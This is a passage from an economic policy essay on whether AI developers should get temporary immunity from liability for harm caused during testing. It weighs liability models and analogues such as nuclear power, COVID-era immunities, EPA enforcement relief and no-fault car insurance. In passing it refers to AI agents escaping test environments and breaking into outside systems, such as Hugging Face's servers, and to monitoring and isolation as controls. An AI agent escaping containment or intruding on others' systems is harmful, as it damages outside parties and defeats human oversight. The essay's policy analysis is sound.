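Liability also affects how many tests the developer runs. If the example gives the cost of one series of tests, the developer expects to bear $5.7 million under strict liability for all harm, including damages, $4.2 million under negligence if it meets the standard, and $2.8 million under immunity. A series worth $5 million to the developer would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. A series worth $3 million would go ahead only under immunity, even though precautions and expected losses, including those of outsiders, would then total $9.5 million.

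Shavell was the first to work out this gap between negligence and strict liability. American courts usually reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Large hacking tests by AI agents may currently be uncommon enough to qualify. Routine tests of how well an agent uses websites are probably too common, but on Shavell's view that should not exempt them from strict liability.

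If tests catch flaws before release, a series of tests may be worth more to society than to the developer, and developers may run too few under present law. Immunity is a poor way to encourage more testing. When negligence law works well, a careful developer pays no damages anyway, so immunity makes testing cheaper only by letting the developer spend less on care. A grant or tax credit for tests could encourage testing without reducing care. The case for immunity is stronger if courts often hold careful developers liable by mistake, or if the cost of defending a suit deters tests even when the developer would win.

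### Harm that is hard to trace, and the cost of suing

American courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose a company faces a 3 per cent yearly chance of a certain kind of break-in by criminals and a further 2 per cent chance of one by a single developer's escaped agents. If a break-in leaves no trace of who did it, the probability that the developer was responsible is 40 per cent. Because this is below 50 per cent, the developer never pays for such break-ins and in effect already has immunity for them.

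Courts could instead make the developer pay 40 per cent of the loss each time. With a loss of $100 million, expected damages would be 5 per cent of $40 million, or $2 million a year, which equals the expected harm that the developer causes. Shavell shows that this proportional rule can restore the right incentive, provided that the court can estimate the probabilities. When injurers often escape detection, courts can also increase the award against those who are caught. If victims of a $100 million accident succeed only 30 per cent of the time, damages of about $333 million would make expected liability equal to the harm.

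Poor traceability also weakens a developer's own stake in preventing accidents, because customers cannot leave over an accident that nobody connects with the developer. An immune developer may therefore remain careful about spectacular failures but neglect less noticeable ones, such as password theft.

Liability also brings legal and administrative costs, which several estimates that Shavell cites put at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. It is worth this expense only if the accidents it prevents save more. In the example where the developer's own stake is small, liability for 30 per cent of the harm reduces total costs by $2.9 million compared with immunity and leads to about $1 million of expected damages, so it is worth having even if legal costs add another $1 million. Where the developer's own stake is large, the same liability reduces total costs by only $0.25 million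 and leads to $0.375 million of expected damages, so legal costs equal to the damages would outweigh the benefit. The case for immunity is therefore strongest for a developer that would be very careful anyway, although its victims would still go uncompensated.

### Liability insurance

Whether immunity affects an insured developer's care depends on what the insurer can observe, because the insurer pays the damages. Suppose a policy covers the whole $30 million that the developer in the first example expects to owe after an accident. If the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and sets the premium to match the risk, each improvement in safety lowers the premium, so the developer chooses the same 3.3 per cent risk as it would without insurance.

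If the premium doesn't depend on how much care the developer takes, the developer loses only its own stake in an accident and accepts a risk of 6.7 per cent. The risk is the same as under immunity, but the policy pays the victims. Insurers know this, and Shavell shows that when they cannot observe care, risk-averse buyers end up with partial cover. For example, if the developer has to bear the first $10 million, the risk falls to 5 per cent.

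For this reason, compulsory insurance, which Charlie Bullock suggested in the Illinois debate, would improve care only if insurers could inspect how developers run their tests. If they couldn't, it would guarantee compensation but could reduce care further.

### Companies that cannot pay, and companies that can

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do, and notes that these can be firms as well as individuals. Under strict liability they take too little care, because they cannot lose more than their assets. Under negligence, a modest shortfall in assets may not reduce their care, because meeting the standard can still be cheaper than risking everything they own.

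A hypothetical start-up is worth $25 million in total. An accident would cost it $10 million in lost business, leaving at most $15 million for victims. With liability, it stands to lose all $25 million (T is 25) and accepts an accident risk of 8 per cent. With immunity, T falls to 10, precautions are no longer worth buying and the risk rises to 10 per cent. Immunity makes little difference here because liability is already a weak incentive when a developer has so little money to pay victims. Utah's requirement of adequate funds addresses this weakness.

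Several leading AI developers, or their parent companies, are worth more than a trillion dollars. The Illinois bill would start to block suits at $1 billion in property damage, which is less than 0.1% of such a company's value. The bill would therefore remove liability for many accidents that the largest developers could easily afford to pay for, so it cannot be defended on the ground that such claims would be uncollectable anyway.

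Even a very large developer could not pay in full for the worst accidents. If a model helped to cause $5 trillion of harm, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay a fifth at most, and probably much less, since its share price would collapse as the claims arrived. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so neither liability nor reputation gives them a financial reason to treat a $20 trillion accident as worse than a $5 trillion one. With or without immunity, preventing harm on that scale has to depend mostly on rules that apply before the accident.

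A rich company can also try to make itself judgment-proof by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Oil shippers began reorganizing to limit their exposure when Congress moved to lift the caps on spill liability in 1990. A legislature that keeps liability for AI testing should check that the parent company has to pay.

### When care means delay

For a developer racing to release first, the main drawback of a precaution may be the weeks it takes. Suppose this delay doubles the effective price of precautions, which has the same effect as halving everything the developer stands to lose. The developer then chooses a risk of 4/T instead of 2/T. In the first example, the risk under patchy liability rises from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent. Under immunity, the developer takes no precautions and the risk stays at the full 10 per cent.

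How much care a developer takes also depends on its rivals. A developer loses less from a month's delay if its competitors are also pausing to make their tests safer, and more if they are cutting corners. Liability for all developers may therefore increase care, and immunity for all may reduce it, by more than the simple calculation suggests.

A race can also increase a developer's own stake. A developer may lose its lead if an accident forces it to stop and rebuild its systems, as OpenAI risked when it delayed training runs after the July break-in. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between a leader with a position to protect and a laggard that can only catch up by taking risks.

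### Victims who can protect themselves

The basic model assumes that only the injurer can prevent accidents, but Hugging Face could have made its servers more secure. A company has less reason to take such precautions if it will be fully compensated for every loss. It would have more reason under immunity, because victims would bear the whole loss. A supporter of immunity might conclude that it simply moves responsibility to those best placed to defend their own computers.

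This argument is flawed because negligence already leaves victims with part of the risk. If the developer took reasonable care, the victim bears its own loss and so has good reason to take precautions. Shavell finds that when both sides can prevent accidents, having no liability is worse than negligence, because it removes the injurer's incentive to take care and isn't needed to give the victim one. Some victims can't protect themselves under either rule. For example, no precaution would protect an innocent person in Philadelphia against a fabricated witness account.

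Unlike strangers, customers who know how risky each company's product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so sellers will take proper care even without liability. Sellers lose this incentive when customers know only the average risk. Shavell's example is a town where diners know how often restaurants cause food poisoning but cannot tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that spent more on hygiene could not charge more for its meals, so no restaurant would spend more.

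People who volunteer for a test after being told frankly about its dangers are most like well-informed customers, so immunity from their claims may do little to reduce the developer's care. Outsiders such as Hugging Face cannot negotiate a price or refuse the risk. Their losses affect the developer only through the courts, public authorities, or customers who take the accident as a warning about the product.

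### Models of AI testing

In economic models of AI regulation by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, a developer can test an algorithm on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The algorithm may harm the whole population, but the developer bears only as much of that harm as a single household does. In a population of 99 households, the developer would be willing to release an algorithm up to 100 times as harmful as society should accept.

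In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chooses how novel, and therefore how risky, to make its algorithm. Unlimited liability produces the best outcome. Requiring official approval before release does not, because developers still choose designs that are too risky. If liability is capped at the developer's revenue, it no longer achieves the best outcome alone, but liability combined with compulsory testing achieves it whenever a test is worth running. With compulsory testing but no liability, both the design and the release decision are wrong.

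This result supports liability after release, but it does not apply to a test that can do $100 million of damage. A supporter of temporary immunity could point out that the combined policy makes the developer liable only in the second period, after the test. In this model, however, harm depends on the number of users, and the test involves a vanishingly small group of them, so it hurts almost nobody. The July break-in did not need any users.

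By 2025 the economists had changed their model and their recommendation. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assume that larger tests are more informative but do more harm, and that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Liability, which charges developers for the harm they actually cause, gives the right result if everyone agrees about the risks, but it fails if developers are too optimistic, because they expect to pay less than they will. Charging in advance for expected harm could correct this, but the regulator would have to know what each developer believed, and developers could lower their bills by pretending to be pessimistic.

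They propose a two-stage solution. A regulator first either allows immediate release or orders a test and limits its size, then uses the results to approve the algorithm or withdraw it. In the model, this achieves the best outcome even when developers cannot pay for all the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) keep this recommendation in *Regulating artificial intelligence*.

The two versions seem to disagree about whether official approval is enough because approval has a different task in each. In the 2023 version, the developer could respond to the approval rule by designing a riskier algorithm. In the 2025 version, the algorithm already exists and the regulator controls every remaining decision. A real developer makes design choices throughout testing, so the 2023 warning that approval may not be enough still applies.

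In the 2025 paper's model, liability reduces the risks that developers take, except for a developer that sees no danger at all. The paper also remarks that holding developers liable can lead to excessive risk-taking. This excess remains under liability because developers are optimistic, so the remark is not an argument for immunity. In the worked example, a developer that believes the risk is half its true level chooses a risk of 6.7 per cent under patchy liability, where a realistic one would choose 3.3 per cent. Under immunity, the optimistic developer takes no precautions.

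The two-stage policy makes liability during the test unnecessary only because the regulator sets the number of users directly and the model gives the developer no other choice to make during the test. The model leaves out isolated computers, monitoring staff and decisions to stop after a warning, so it cannot show how removing liability would affect them. Two tests of the same size can carry very different risks, as the history of the July exam suggests. A regulator that controlled only the size of a test could respond to careless developers by ordering smaller tests, but it would then learn less from each one.

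## What changes when the immunity is meant to expire

The calculations so far are based on permanent immunity. A developer whose immunity ends on a known date can also change when it runs its tests and which precautions it pays for, and it can lobby to have the date moved.

The invented developer from the earlier example stands to lose $130 million from an accident under full liability and $30 million under immunity. The $100 million difference is the harm to outsiders. This time there is only one precaution, which cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 10 to 2 per cent. That reduction is worth $10.4 million a year to the developer if it is fully liable and $2.4 million if it is immune.

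### Precautions that last and precautions that don't

Suppose the precaution is to employ staff who watch each run and can stop it, at a cost of 5 a year. A liable developer employs them because they reduce its expected losses by 10.4. In an immune year, it gains a net 2.6 by doing without them, while the expected loss to outsiders rises by 8. It employs them again when liability returns.

The same reduction in risk could instead come from equipment, such as an isolated set of computers, that costs 20 and lasts for the four years of the testing programme. If only the first year is immune, the equipment saves the developer 2.4 in that year and 10.4 in each of the other three, or 33.6 in total, so the developer still buys it. If the developer expects all four years to be immune, the equipment saves only 9.6, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

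| Immune years out of four | What the equipment saves the developer | Bought at a price of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | Yes |
| First only | 33.6 | Yes |
| First two | 25.6 | Yes |
| First three | 17.6 | No |
| All four | 9.6 | No |

A short immunity mainly puts at risk the precautions that a developer has to pay for on every run. Of the measures OpenAI took after the July break-in, a one-year immunity would be more likely to weaken the extra monitoring than the isolated environments, because the company can cut monitoring back at any time and restore it later.

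However, a developer that expects to go on testing indefinitely may do better to install the equipment a year late, since waiting saves a year of wear worth 5 and gives up protection worth only 2.4. Some equipment also costs money to run or slows the work down, and a developer may keep it but switch it off.

### Risky tests moved into the window

If a developer runs a series of tests in the year after the immunity ends, it spends 5 on safety staff and faces a 2 per cent chance of losing 130, an expected loss of 2.6. The total is 7.6. If it runs the same tests in the immune year without the staff, it faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 3. Running the tests early saves it 4.6, so it will do so unless rushing costs more than that. The change raises outsiders' expected loss from 2 to 10.

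Testing earlier finds flaws earlier, which a sponsor of the immunity might welcome. But developers gain the most from moving up the tests that could do outsiders the most harm, and hurrying to run them before the immunity expires leaves less time to prepare.

The shift also makes the results of temporary immunity hard to interpret. Accidents will be concentrated in the immunity period partly because developers run their dangerous tests then. They will become rarer afterwards partly because those tests are already done, but a simple comparison of the two periods would attribute the whole drop to the return of liability.

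### Harm that appears after the deadline

If the immunity covers everything the developer does before it expires, later losses, such as those from a criminal using stolen passwords, don't affect the developer's choices, and the developer has no more reason to be careful on the last day than on the first. If the immunity covers only harm suffered before it expires, the developer has to consider the harm its testing could cause after that date.

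If half of the outside harm, or 50, would appear after the immunity ends, the developer stands to lose 80 instead of 30 under the narrower rule. The precaution is then worth 6.4 a year, so the developer keeps the staff. It would keep them as long as at least about a third of the harm came late. The choice of date can therefore determine whether anyone watches the tests, but only if victims can trace late harm to the developer. If protection depends on the date of the act, the developer's own logs also matter, because they may be the only evidence of when an agent acted.

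### Hopes of renewal

A developer decides whether to buy equipment based on how long it expects the immunity to last, even if the statute gives a different date. In the example, suppose the law grants one year of immunity and Congress may then extend it to cover the other three. The equipment is worth buying only if the developer thinks the chance of an extension is below about 57 per cent. If it thinks the chance is higher, the temporary immunity discourages lasting investment just as a longer one would, even if Congress never extends it.

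The hope of renewal might also encourage care, if a bad accident would turn legislators against the immunity. Three more years of immunity would save this developer 13.8. If it were certain to get them unless it had an accident, it would stand to lose 43.8 from an accident in the first year instead of 30. The precaution would then be worth 3.5, which is still less than the staff would cost. The incentive is even weaker when one law covers the whole industry, because a rival's accident could end the immunity however careful this developer had been.

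How likely renewal is depends on politics, and here the history of earlier shields is informative.

### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get a commercial nuclear industry started, and set it to last ten years. It has since extended the law five times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The 2005 extension ran to the end of 2025. In 2024 Congress moved the date to 31 December 2065, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), so the law is now due to last 108 years.

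The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, pressed for the latest renewal of the Price-Anderson Act before the previous extension expired, in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*. Opponents complained that the renewal passed without a hearing (Beyond Nuclear's *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act*).

The end date has also mattered less than it seems to. It limits only the government's power to bring new reactors into the scheme. A reactor already covered stays covered for as long as it operates, so an owner that built under the Act never had to plan for its protection to expire.

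Price-Anderson caps liability instead of abolishing it. Owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a surcharge. That makes about $16.3 billion available for one accident, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond it. After a severe radioactive release, the owner must waive most legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to win their case than under ordinary negligence law.

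For the owner at fault, though, the financial incentive is weak. In a $10 billion accident, insurance would cover the first $500 million, and owners would cover the rest by paying $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner would pay no more for the reactor that failed than for any other, about 1 per cent of the harm. Insurance premiums add little pressure because they are small, averaging roughly $1.5 million per site for 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Sharing the bill equally does give every owner a reason to worry about how the others run their plants.

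An owner's own stake is much larger. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in payments under the Act, in current dollars, and it wrecked a nearly new reactor. No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance. This safety record doesn't show whether the Act made reactors more or less safe, because the Act covered every commercial reactor in the country, leaving no fully liable ones for comparison, and all of them also operated under federal licences and inspections.

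The worst accidents, however, could cause more damage than the American liability limit would cover. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion. The American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

The Act has different rules for the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites. The government pays all of the damages they owe, but it can fine them for safety violations, and their staff can be prosecuted for knowing and wilful ones. An AI bill could use the same arrangement.

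### COVID-19 vaccines and treatments

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 is closer to an immunity for testing. It allows the US health secretary to block suits over vaccines, tests, drugs and other products used against a health emergency. The protection also covers their development and clinical trials. People can sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Others who are injured can apply to a federal compensation programme, which is separate from the permanent scheme for childhood vaccines.

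The secretary issued the COVID-19 declaration in March 2020, backdated it to February and set it to run until October 2024. Amendments extended it, and one in December 2024 moved the end to 31 December 2029, although the government had declared the public health emergency over in May 2023. *Holding Polluters Accountable in Times of Climate and Covid Risk* complains that emergency exemptions often last well beyond the emergency. The paper concerns pollution rules, but the COVID-19 declaration fits its complaint.

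The immunity's effect on manufacturers' care is much harder to determine. The leading vaccines went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before regulators authorised them, and a company with a dangerous vaccine would have lost an enormous market. The US government also paid for much of the development and ordered doses in advance. No manufacturer was making a comparable product for Americans without immunity, so there is no comparison group. The case suggests that close official supervision can keep testing rigorous when injured people can't sue, but it provides little evidence about developers that nobody supervises.

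### Nursing homes

Many states gave health care providers immunity during the pandemic. New York's version, passed in April 2020, protected hospitals and nursing homes from liability for negligence in treating patients during the emergency. It did not cover gross negligence or recklessness, but decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or supplies did not count as either. The immunity therefore extended to understaffing, the failing for which a badly run nursing home was most likely to be sued.

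New York narrowed its immunity law in August 2020 and repealed it in April 2021. A state appeals court held in 2022 that the repeal did not revive claims over earlier conduct, so families whose relatives were harmed while the immunity applied could still have their cases blocked. Florida, by contrast, passed protection for health care providers in 2021 and extended it the next year to June 2023. So renewal is common, but a developer can't count on it.

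No study seems to have isolated the effect of these laws on the quality of care, which would be difficult to measure. In March 2020 federal officials suspended most routine inspections of nursing homes and told the homes to keep visitors out, which removed two other groups who might have noticed neglect. Staff fell ill and protective equipment ran short. New York also granted immunity while its epidemic was among the worst in the country, so a high death rate there isn't evidence that the immunity made homes careless.

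Older research gives some reason to expect immunity to have a modest effect. *Relationship between Quality of Care and Negligence Litigation in Nursing Homes* (Studdert et al., 2011) matched claims against 1,465 American homes with measures of their quality. Homes with some of the best inspection records had a 40 per cent chance of being sued in a given year, against 47 per cent for homes with some of the worst. If good care does so little to prevent lawsuits, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak reason to provide it, and immunity removes less of the incentive to be careful than its opponents fear. But all the homes in the study could be sued, so it can't show how they would behave with immunity.

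### The EPA's relaxed enforcement in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US pollution regulators offered temporary protection from some penalties, and researchers could partly measure the effects. On 20 March 2020 the American Petroleum Institute asked President Trump for leniency over routine testing and reporting. Six days later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling and reports if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause.

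*COVID-19 Implications for EPA’s Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program*, a memorandum by the agency's head of enforcement, Bodine (2020), sets out the terms. Companies had to make every effort to comply, record what they had missed and why, and return to compliance as soon as possible. The policy did not cover crimes or accidental releases, and states could take a different approach. It offered regulatory relief, not immunity. It applied from 13 March until the agency ended it on 31 August, a date announced two months earlier in EPA's *COVID-19 Enforcement and Compliance Resources* (2020).

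The relief depended on when the conduct happened, so after the window closed, companies were still protected for what they had done during it. Bodine also told them they would generally not have to catch up on missed checks that were due more often than every three months. Some of the pollution from those months would therefore never appear in any company's records.

The best-known estimate of the effect comes from Persico and Johnson's *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021). They compared how air pollution changed in counties with many industrial sites that report toxic releases and in counties with fewer, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. After the announcement, pollution in the counties with more sites rose by 11.8 per cent relative to the others. They also associated the extra pollution with 53 per cent more COVID-19 cases and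 10.6 per cent more deaths.

An earlier version, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020), gives more detail on the method. The industrial group was the top third of counties, those with six or more sites. The increase was 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre, based on daily readings of fine particles from 24 February to 25 April. This estimate accounts for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, as measured by their mobile phones.

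The health estimates are less reliable than the pollution estimate. Kowalski's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reports that a version from the summer of 2020 had 39 per cent more cases and 19 per cent more deaths. Both figures changed considerably before publication. The pollution estimate, which is the one relevant to how careful companies were, stayed at 12 or 13 per cent throughout.

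Even that estimate has a serious problem, because almost everything else changed in the same few weeks. Lockdowns emptied the roads and closed some factories. Fine particles did not fall in proportion to nitrogen dioxide from traffic because, as NASA explains, the chemistry linking the two is not linear. An industrial county and a quieter one might therefore have diverged for reasons unrelated to the EPA. The phone data account for some of this, but they measure people's movements, not factory emissions.

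Inspectors also stayed at home. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* reports that the Texas state agency pursued 40 per cent fewer violations than a year before, and that Pennsylvania's regulator carried out 37 per cent fewer inspections after its shutdown began. Numerous states also adopted their own relief policies, which *Enforcement Discretion Policies in the United States* (Evans, Grant and colleagues, 2022) examines. The 11.8 per cent may therefore reflect both the promise not to fine companies and a lower chance of catching them.

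Andrew Wheeler, who then ran the EPA, told Kowalski that the changes were procedural and that he had not seen the study. Persico accepted that there might be "some partial truth" in the claim that companies' legal limits were unchanged. But companies file routine reports because they can be fined for not filing them, and without the reports a fault may go unrepaired for longer. Relief from paperwork could therefore plausibly increase pollution even if no one decided to pollute.

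A smaller study points weakly in the same direction. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) paired a Californian county with four oil refineries with a similar county without any, and did the same for a manufacturing county. Fine-particle levels in the refinery county stayed at their average for the previous decade despite the lockdown. With only two pairs of counties, local weather or a single plant could explain the result.

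### Did companies report less?

Companies measured their pollution less often. *More Permission to Pollute*, by Nost, Breseman and colleagues, reports that they carried out about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40 per cent. Only 325 facilities formally told the EPA that COVID-19 had kept them from filing their water pollution reports, while 16,550 filed late or not at all. Missing reports were already common, though, and that total was only the fourth highest for those months in 20 years. The fall in smokestack tests is more striking, but some of it must reflect closed plants and testing crews that could not travel.

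Reports of spills and other accidents also fell. In *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*, Sathananthan (2022) found that the national hotline received 1,508 fewer reports while the policy was in force than the average for 2019 and 2021, a drop of 14 per cent. She assumes that as many accidents happened as usual, and so attributes the drop to underreporting.

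There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the policy expressly kept the duty to report accidental releases, so a company that didn't report a spill took the same legal risk as before. Second, the share of reports that name no responsible party stayed at about 45 per cent during the policy. Sathananthan takes these reports to come from passers-by, so their share should have risen if companies had been hiding spills while the public went on reporting them. A slower economy with fewer spills explains the figures at least as well.

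### Coal plants without inspectors

The federal government shutdown of 2018–19, a year before the pandemic, provided a cleaner test. The EPA sent nearly all its pollution inspectors home for 30 days. The law and the fines stayed the same, so the shutdown gave companies no immunity, but for that month they had much less reason to expect a penalty.

Zhang, Li and Khanna (2020), in *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation*, compared satellite readings of the haze within three kilometres of 204 coal-fired power plants with readings for the same dates in the previous five years. The haze was about 15 per cent thicker while the inspectors were away. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which smokestack sensors measure continuously, did not increase.

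That contrast makes the study persuasive, because bad weather or higher demand for electricity should have affected the gases as well. *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025), a later account, put the increase in particles at 15 to 20 per cent and reported that it disappeared when inspections resumed. It also ruled out a change in the type of coal or in the boilers.

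Coal plants catch particles with electrostatic precipitators, which are expensive to install and use electricity whenever they run. A month is too short for a plant to remove this equipment, but an operator can turn it down in minutes. Nobody saw operators do this, and the researchers call it their "best guess" in a passage quoted in E&E News' *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*. If they are right, the plants kept the lasting equipment and saved on the cost of running it, as the model predicts.

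Firms in financial trouble show a similar pattern. Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 American companies that went bankrupt and found that they exceeded water pollution limits 50 per cent more often as bankruptcy approached, then returned to normal after filing. These companies had no immunity, but they had little left to lose, and their care fell and recovered within a few years.

The coal study's comparison of two gases may be its most useful part for AI testing. Operators were no less careful about pollution that an automatic sensor was recording, even while every inspector was at home. Temporary immunity might similarly preserve some of the care that the loss of liability would otherwise remove, if it required developers to keep tamper-proof logs of every run and send them to someone outside the company. But the sensors worked because the plants could still be fined for the pollution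 they recorded. If the immunity blocked penalties as well as lawsuits, developers would have to risk losing something else they valued over what the logs showed, such as the immunity itself.

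## Evidence from drivers: no-fault car insurance

The pollution cases concerned fines and inspections. No-fault car insurance removed the other kind of legal pressure, lawsuits by injured people, for tens of millions of American drivers.

Under tort law, a careless driver's liability insurer usually pays the people the driver injures. Under a no-fault law, injured people claim their medical bills and lost wages from their own insurers, whoever caused the crash. They can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a threshold. Some states set the threshold as a dollar amount of medical expenses, and others describe the kind of injury, such as "permanent serious disfigurement". Suppose the threshold is $500, and a driver runs a red light and leaves someone with a sore neck and $300 of doctor's bills. The victim's own insurer pays the bills, but the victim gets no compensation for the pain.

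Saskatchewan adopted the first no-fault scheme in 1946. Massachusetts followed in 1971, and by 1976 sixteen American states had one. Supporters wanted to pay victims faster and spend less on lawyers. They also thought the courts distributed compensation badly. *No-Fault Drives Again* (Hager, 1998) cites an estimate that victims who lost less than $500 received four and a half times their loss on average, while those who lost more than $25,000 received about a third of their loss.

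A no-fault law gives careless drivers partial immunity from lawsuits. Every American scheme still allows suits for deaths and the most serious injuries, and damage to vehicles stays under the old liability rules. Even so, the laws block a large share of claims. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimated that modest thresholds for suing halved the number of successful tort claimants, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, 70 per cent of accident victims in no-fault states could not bring any tort claim, with the share ranging from 48 per cent in Massachusetts to 79 per cent in Hawaii.

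No-fault laws became the most studied limit on liability because some states adopted them and others didn't, which created a natural experiment. Every state counts its road deaths, so researchers can compare the no-fault states with the 34 that kept tort law. Nuclear reactors and COVID-19 vaccines had no such comparison group.

### The early studies disagreed

In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes compared fatal accident rates across states and years. She controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and each state's population size and density. She found more fatal accidents under no-fault, with the largest increases in the states that restricted lawsuits most. One would expect this pattern if the fear of being sued had been keeping drivers careful.

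Paul Zador and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that Landes had left out changes in drinking ages, speed limits, motorcycle helmet laws and car size. They also argued that her method of working out which thresholds did harm was statistically invalid. When they reran her calculations in 1986 on a longer set of data, they got the opposite result, according to the literature review in Cohen and Dehejia (2003), *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*. Kochanowski and Young had found no significant effect a year earlier.

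*Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo, 1984), a US Department of Transportation study, used a simpler method. Gallo compared the fall in each no-fault state's accident rate, using up to four years before and after its law, with the fall in the 34 tort states over the same years. This cancels out nationwide changes such as the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. The change in fatal accidents differed between the two groups by less than 1 per cent, and Gallo concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect.

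Accident rates vary so much between states that Gallo's test could detect only a change of at least 7 per cent in fatal accidents, or 8 per cent in injury accidents. Six tort states, for example, diverged significantly from the tort average without having adopted no-fault. His study is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a rise of 5 or 6 per cent.

### Which states chose no-fault

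Legislatures did not adopt these laws at random, and states that chose no-fault may already have had unusual roads or drivers. Between 1982 and 1994 the injury rate in no-fault states was 23 per cent higher than in tort states, but the fatal accident rate was 15 per cent lower. The lower death rate does not show that no-fault saves lives, because tort states also had more speeding, more drinking, more driving on dangerous rural roads and fewer emergency medical services.

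Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied all the states from 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that accident rates influence which states choose no-fault. They found significantly higher fatal accident rates under no-fault. The commonly quoted increase of 5.5 to 9.9 per cent seems to come from a working paper with almost the same title, *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covered only 1982 to 1994. By 1982 all sixteen no-fault states had had their laws for years, so the working paper contains few changes from tort to no-fault and mainly compares different states with each other. Its result therefore depends on how well it adjusts for other differences between states, such as speeding and alcohol. The published version has better data because it covers the years in which the laws took effect.

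In the same year, David Loughran, an economist at the nonprofit research institute RAND, reached the opposite conclusion. He found no evidence that adopting no-fault had increased fatal accidents in the sixteen states between 1967 and 1989. He also found no link between no-fault and a state's overall rates of accidents or negligent driving. His period largely overlaps with that of Cummins and colleagues, so the disagreement must come mostly from how they each adjusted for differences between states. That is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

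### Six per cent or ten?

Most of the sixteen states made car insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault. Insurance may make drivers less careful, so in a study of the no-fault laws alone, the effect of insurance could look like an effect of no-fault. To separate the two effects, Cohen and Dehejia used data from 1970 to 1998 and in effect compared states that had both laws with states that had only compulsory insurance. They left out states that had added no-fault benefits without restricting lawsuits.

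They also checked whether states had adopted no-fault in response to a recent jump in deaths, which would have made the laws look more harmful or more helpful than they were. States do not seem to have done so. A state's income, crime, population and age profile correctly predicted whether it had no-fault about 77 per cent of the time, and adding recent changes in deaths and in uninsured driving raised this by only one percentage point.

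The study estimates that no-fault increases road deaths by about 6 per cent, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year. But *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the same study, gives about 10 per cent, or 5,160 to 6,450 deaths.

The higher numbers fit the paper's results table, where the main estimate is 2.58 extra deaths a year for every 100,000 people. In a country of 200 to 250 million people, that comes to 5,160 to 6,450 deaths a year. The average state in the data had about 4.7 million people and roughly 1,000 road deaths a year, so the estimate implies about 122 more deaths a year in such a state, a rise of 12 per cent.

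The two figures can be reconciled. The higher death toll assumes that the whole country had no-fault. The average no-fault state had about 5.8 million people, so sixteen of them would have had about 94 million. For those states alone, the estimate gives about 2,400 extra deaths, which is 6 per cent of a national total of 40,000. On this reading, deaths rose by 6 per cent nationally but by about twice that in the states that changed their law. But the paper doesn't give this explanation, and the 6 per cent may come from a different calculation. The published version, Cohen and Dehejia (2004), also gives 6 per cent.

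A rise of 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with Gallo's test, which should have detected it. When the economists used only the four-year window around each law, their estimate fell to 0.76 deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly 4 per cent, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. A narrow window is less vulnerable to slow changes unrelated to the law, but it discards more than half of the data and may miss the response of drivers who take years to notice that the rules have changed. If drivers respond slowly, a short immunity would change their behaviour less than a permanent one.

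### What compulsory insurance does to driving

Drivers with liability insurance are like drivers who can't be sued, since someone else pays for most of the harm they do. Cohen and Dehejia therefore estimated the effect of insurance separately, using tort states that made it compulsory. These laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 per cent. Road deaths rose by about 2 per cent for each percentage point drop in that share.

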